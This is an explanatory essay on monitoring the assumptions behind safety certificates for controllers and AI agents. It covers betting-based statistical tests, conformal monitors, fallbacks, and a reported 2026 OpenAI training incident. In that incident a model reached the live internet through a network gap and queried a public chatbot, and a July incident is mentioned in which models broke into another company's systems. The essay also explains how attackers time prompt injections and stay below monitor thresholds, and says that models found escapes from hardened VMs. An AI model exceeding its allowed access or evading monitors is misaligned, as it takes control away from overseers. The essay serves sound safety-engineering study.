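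Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may be very different in other settings. But for the certificate, it matters only that the teammates' behaviour depends on the model at all. A cautious engineer could list cheating as a possible outcome and treat its probability as unknown. The certificate would then hold for any kind of teammate, but the filter would have to forbid every action that becomes dangerous when a teammate cheats.

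### Outcomes that nobody listed

The list of a payment tool's possible outcomes needs "unknown" as well as success and failure because, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, the connection can break before the answer arrives. The agent then cannot tell whether the money has moved. If it tries again, it may pay the invoice twice, and if it assumes success, it may leave the invoice unpaid. The filter also cannot read whether the invoice is paid when the outcome is unknown.

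Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and software. The protocol's standard labels are only rough hints about a tool's effects, and they cannot fully express any of the information needed to rule out failures like the double payment.

A list can also become incomplete when the software changes. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) found a command that creates a GitHub repository. If the caller leaves out the privacy setting, the repository is private in version 1.4 of the tool but public in version 1.3. An agent can prepare such a call under version 1.4 and wait for approval. If an engineer goes back to version 1.3 in the meantime, the same call publishes the code. Logs of such calls from version 1.4 would contain no public repository, however many calls they recorded.

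Such changes seem uncommon. Kim and Kang analysed 32 official releases, and 29 needed no special treatment. Explicitly setting the repository to private also worked in both versions. Their general remedy is to record which version of the tool the agent saw when it prepared the call, and to let another version carry out the call only if its effects stay within the original approval. In a comparison with six waiting calls, this allowed the three that still created private repositories and blocked the three that would have created public ones.

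Baheri and Wei note that adding outcomes to a list never invalidates the certificate, so an engineer who is unsure could list every state as a possible outcome of every action. On the 50-state grid, this would increase the radius from 0.17 to 0.36. Each permitted move could then lead directly to harm with a probability of at least 18%. A single move would therefore exceed the 10% budget, and the only filter left would be the one that halts immediately.

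## Detecting that the assumptions have failed

An engineer who cannot make a disturbance model wide enough to cover everything can instead watch for signs that the model is wrong, usually by monitoring the residual, which is the difference between the measured and predicted states. In the lane example, the model without wind predicts a next position of 0.9x(k), so the residual x(k+1) − 0.9x(k) equals the push w(k).

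The vehicle with worn steering from the earlier example has w = 0.15x. If it starts at x = 0.1, a monitor that checks whether |w| is at most 0.1 raises its first alarm at step 39, nine steps before the vehicle leaves its lane.

Comparing each push with the position gives much more warning. The ratio w/x is 0.15 at every step. Wind that blows independently of the vehicle would almost never produce a constant ratio, so two or three measurements reveal the pattern. If random wind with a standard deviation of 0.02 also blows, the ratio takes roughly ten steps to stand out clearly from the noise. But an engineer will build this monitor only after thinking of worn steering or something else that pushes in proportion to x.

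Some failures cannot be detected from the residuals. Suppose there is no wind, but the position sensor has read 0.4 too high since the vehicle set out. The steering corrects for a deviation that isn't there, and the vehicle settles at −1.2, outside the lane, while the sensor reads −0.8. The residuals calculated from these readings are all −0.08, which is within the bound. A vehicle with a perfect sensor in a steady wind of −0.08 would produce exactly the same readings from inside the lane, so no monitor that uses only this sensor can tell the two vehicles apart.

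### What data can refute

In a stricter version of the residual check, called model invalidation, control engineers test whether any disturbance that the model allows could have produced the measurements. If none could, the model is wrong. Passing the test doesn't show that the model is correct, because other models can fit the same data.

The worn steering shows that fitting the data so far is weak evidence for a disturbance model. Until the alarm, the steering's pushes fit both "any push of at most 0.1" and "w = 0.15x", so the engineer has to choose between a safe model and an unsafe one on other grounds, such as knowing how steering wears.

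Unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao introduced in the 1990s, applies the same logic to controllers. In *Controller Parameter Adaptation Algorithm Using Unfalsified Control Theory and Gradient Method*, Jun and Safonov (2002) explain that measurements falsify a controller when they are enough to deduce that it would violate the performance specification if it were in the loop, so the controller need not have run. For each candidate, the engineer calculates a fictitious reference, the reference signal that would have made this candidate produce exactly the recorded commands.

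Suppose each candidate controller sets the command to θ times the error, and the log contains a command of 2. A controller with θ = 5 would have given that command only at an error of 0.4. If the specification allows errors of at most 0.3, this one measurement rules out θ = 5. A controller with θ = 10 would have given the command at an error of 0.2, so it remains a candidate.

Because the method makes almost no assumptions about the plant, it cannot predict the plant's future behaviour, including stability, as Jun and Safonov accept. In one of their simulations, the gain θ climbed from 0.1 to about 177 and stopped when the data no longer falsified the controller. They note that a later disturbance could start it climbing again. The simulated plant, 1/(s² + 2s), is stable at that gain, but it would be unstable if its actuator also had a small lag, with a time constant of 0.012 units of time.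 Omitted dynamics of this kind destabilised the adaptive controllers of Rohrs and colleagues, and data recorded at low gain would hardly reveal them.

### Betting against an assumption

One push of 0.11 refutes the claim that pushes never exceed 0.1. A claim about probabilities is harder to refute, because even a long run of violations could happen by chance if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that violations occur at most 1% of the time, and the engineer wants an alarm if the true rate is 5%.

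Statisticians have a way to do this that treats the test as a bet. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim at every observation. A violation multiplies the stake by 5, which is 0.05/0.01, and any other observation multiplies it by 0.96, which is 0.95/0.99. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the game is fair. At a lower rate the bettor loses on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100.

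Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm. In a game that is fair or worse for the bettor, the probability that a stake starting at 1 *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%. Otherwise a bettor who stopped on reaching 100 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in such a game.

A monitor checks its data repeatedly, so its limit on false alarms must cover all the checks together. An ordinary statistical test limits false alarms only if it is applied once, to a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates this with an ordinary confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. When the bound was recalculated as new observations arrived, up to 1,000 in total, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10%,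 while a bound based on betting stayed within that limit.

When the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the stake rises on average by

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413

per observation. Reaching ln 100 = 4.6 therefore takes about 112 observations. The real average is a little higher, about 125, because the last violation usually carries the stake well past 100.

This bet is poor at detecting smaller errors. If the true rate is 2%, twice what the engineer claimed, the alarm will probably never come, because the stake shrinks on average at any rate below 2.5%. A bet aimed at 2%, with multipliers of 2 and 0.99, will detect that rate, but only after about 1,240 observations. A bet aimed at 20% takes about 13 observations when the true rate is 20%. An engineer who doesn't know which rate to expect can split the stake among the three bets. If the true rate is 5%, the alarm then comes about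 27 observations later, because the bet suited to that rate starts with only a third of the stake.

A long quiet period also slows the test down. After 1,000 observations without a violation, the stake has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take 29 violations in a row to reach 100, compared with three at the start. The standard remedy is to begin a new bet at every observation and raise an alarm when any of them reaches 100. As Podkopaev and Ramdas explain, this changes the guarantee. A false alarm will eventually happen, and the average time to the first one is only guaranteed to be at least 100 observations. If the engineer can accept an average of one false alarm per 100,000 observations, the alarm level has to be 100,000, and detecting a violation rate of 5% takes around 290 observations.

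### Betting on the order of the data

Conformal test martingales test only whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Unlike the bets above, they need neither a definition of a violation nor a claimed rate. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for a bettor's stake in a fair game.) *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how these tests work.

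The engineer first chooses a score for how strange an observation is, such as the size of a residual. Each new score's p-value is the share of all scores so far, including itself, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the tenth push is larger than all nine before it, its p-value lies between 0 and 0.1. For exchangeable data, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody can expect to make money by betting on them. Prinster and colleagues multiply the stake by 1.5 − p to bet on small p-values, multiply it by 0.5 + p to bet on large ones, or leave it unchanged.

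With the worn steering, each push is larger than all the earlier ones, so the p-values keep getting smaller. A bettor who always bets on small values reaches 100 after about 15 pushes, when the vehicle is only 0.2 from the middle of the lane. The monitor of the bound took until step 39. Betting this way also doesn't require anyone to suspect the steering or think of comparing pushes with positions.

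No observation can multiply the stake by more than 1.5, which limits how quickly the test can raise an alarm. With the alarm set at 100, it would take at least 12 observations even if the wind suddenly became a hurricane. A simple check of the bound would detect the hurricane at once, so it makes sense to run both.

A more serious drawback is that this kind of monitor responds to any change in the data, including harmless ones. A breeze that rose from 0.015 to 0.03 over 15 steps and then stayed there would set off the same alarm as the worn steering.

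### Harmless and harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the quantity that matters to the user, such as a classifier's error rate. Before deployment, they use a labeled sample to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. During deployment, they keep updating a lower limit on the average error rate so far, and raise an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if the data drift continually, as long as the observations are independent.

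They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a network trained on clean images and an alarm meant to go off if the error rate rose by 10%. Blurring the image or drawing a zigzag across it did not consistently set off the alarm. Shifting and distorting the digit did, although this looked like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment, they added three levels of artificial fog to colour pictures, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have raised an alarm every time.

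Averaging over the whole deployment delays detection when a failure starts late, though. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of its first 3,000 pictures, then something breaks and it mislabels 25%. The average error rate passes 10% only after another 1,000 pictures. Starting a new test at every observation shortens this delay but again causes occasional false alarms.

The method also needs to know which predictions were wrong, so its warning will be late if the true labels arrive late. If a hospital takes a month to confirm which patients had sepsis, a monitor of its sepsis prediction program will be at least a month behind.

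Prinster and colleagues take a different approach, which keeps the conformal bets but adapts them to mild changes. In their sepsis example, if a hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the original data cover well, the program reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix of ages, and no alarm follows. In their simulations, an alarm did follow when patients were much older than any in the original data, or when a new strain hit children especially hard. A second monitor, which bets only on the patients' ages, helps find the cause. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between age and illness has probably changed.

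Anyone who relies on a monitor to check a certificate's assumptions has to check the monitor's assumptions too. The limit on false alarms depends on the weights being correct, but the weights are estimates. Prinster and colleagues also note in a footnote to *WATCH* that earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs, though they report that the correction does not affect the experiments.

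Later work has mostly tried to shorten the detection delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that one such method has a shorter expected delay when the average loss rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also aims to bound the probability of false alarms and keep the average delay short. These aims are sensible for a classifier that makes thousands of small mistakes, but less suitable for a system in which a single mistake is a disaster.

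### When an alarm comes too late

The bet against a 1% rate takes at least three violations to reach 100, and usually about six if the true rate is 5%. If each violation has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six violations will cause it.

Choosing a better bet doesn't solve this problem. If the claimed violation rate is 1%, a fair bet pays at most 100 times the stake when a violation occurs. To multiply their wealth by 100, the bettor has to stake all of it, and then loses everything at the first observation without a violation. If an agent can delete a production database, the first clear evidence of a problem may be the deletion itself. Only a filter that blocks the call before it runs, such as Baheri and Wei's, can help in that case.

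Logs also contain no data on conditions that the system has never met. If the steering jams whenever the vehicle is more than 0.5 from the middle, for example, its distance from the middle then grows by 20% a step and it is over the edge within four steps. A log of a million steps nearer the middle contains no sign of this, and the better the controller keeps the vehicle near the middle, the longer such a log will be. The test for missing facts in the tool-using agent had the same gap, because it could not check actions absent from the logs.

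Deliberate testing can fill some of the gap. An engineer could drive the vehicle out to 0.6 on an empty airfield and discover the jam safely. An engineer could likewise test an agent in a copy of the software with nothing valuable in it, though the copy may differ from the original, as simulators differ from real robots.

Attackers are even harder to detect because they choose when the evidence appears. Someone who controls a web page can keep it harmless for months, then add a prompt injection on the day an agent arrives to make a large payment. The earlier clean visits are evidence only of what the page used to contain. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also stay just below its threshold, which for the bet above means causing a violation about 2% of the time indefinitely.

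### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can still respond safely. The system can retreat to a smaller safe set (as in the quadrotor experiments), switch to a fallback controller, or halt. Each response takes time and depends on its own assumptions.

Suppose the alarm in the lane example switches the vehicle to full steering, which corrects by 0.3 a step when new and by 0.15 when worn to half strength. With worn steering, a vehicle at position x moves to 1.2x − 0.15, which is closer to the middle only if x is below 0.75. The vehicle passes that point at step 42, so full steering has to begin within two steps of the alarm at step 39, although the vehicle stays in its lane for nine. A fallback that takes five steps to start, designed on the assumption of nine steps of warning, would start too late to keep the vehicle in its lane.

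This fallback also assumes that the steering still works well enough. If the steering has worn to less than a third of its original strength, then by the time the first push above 0.1 occurs, the vehicle is already too far out for full steering to bring it back. The vehicle is lost even though the monitor works as designed. Comparing pushes with positions would have raised the alarm in time.

Falling back to a smaller safe set works only if the disturbance bound holds on that set's edge, and halting works only if stopping does no harm. No fallback should depend on the part that failed. For example, full steering would act on the same wrong position from the sensor that reads 0.4 too high.

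False alarms matter because each one triggers the fallback. A company that runs 1,000 monitors, each with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, should expect up to ten false alarms. That is tolerable if the fallback is to fly a little higher, but much less so if it is to stop a factory. When the fallback causes little disruption, the engineer can set a lower alarm threshold and get an earlier warning.

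### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a gap in the company's network restrictions. It was working on a search task that should have used only a stored copy of the web, and it sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI had a safety case for this training, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity was safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company on its two assumptions, that "the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

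The first assumption was false, and the second held. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The fallback, an automatic shutdown, did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI had already announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, the stop came about two hours late. The August rules followed a more serious incident in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes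 that the improvements made after July were insufficient.

That is fair for the network restrictions, but the monitoring did better. Fifteen minutes is quick compared with a statistical test that needs 125 observations. Detection could be that fast because any internet access contradicted the assumption, so one event was enough. The alert still came too late to stop the queries the model had sent. They seem to have done little damage, but a more harmful act could have been over just as quickly.

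OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. IANS reports that before resuming, the company wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have testers attack the system again. It also decided not to continue training the model involved.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the measures that followed, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarizes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. Frontier models now train without any internet connection, behind several separate barriers. The company monitors everything these models produce during research, and if the monitoring system detects internet access, it calls the security staff and stops the job automatically.

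OpenAI explains in *Control Room* (2026) that a central system of that name halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. Halting after a breakdown seems safe for a training run, since a false alarm mainly wastes computing time. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. With this system, and an immediate decision after the acknowledgement, the September run would have ended in less than 19 minutes. Most of that time would have passed before the alert, and a faster switch would not shorten that wait.

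OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack the barriers continually. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that these models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Each discovery showed that an assumption about the barriers was wrong before a training run could expose the error by accident. A week without discoveries is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because it covers only the attacks that the current models tried. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power while each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.
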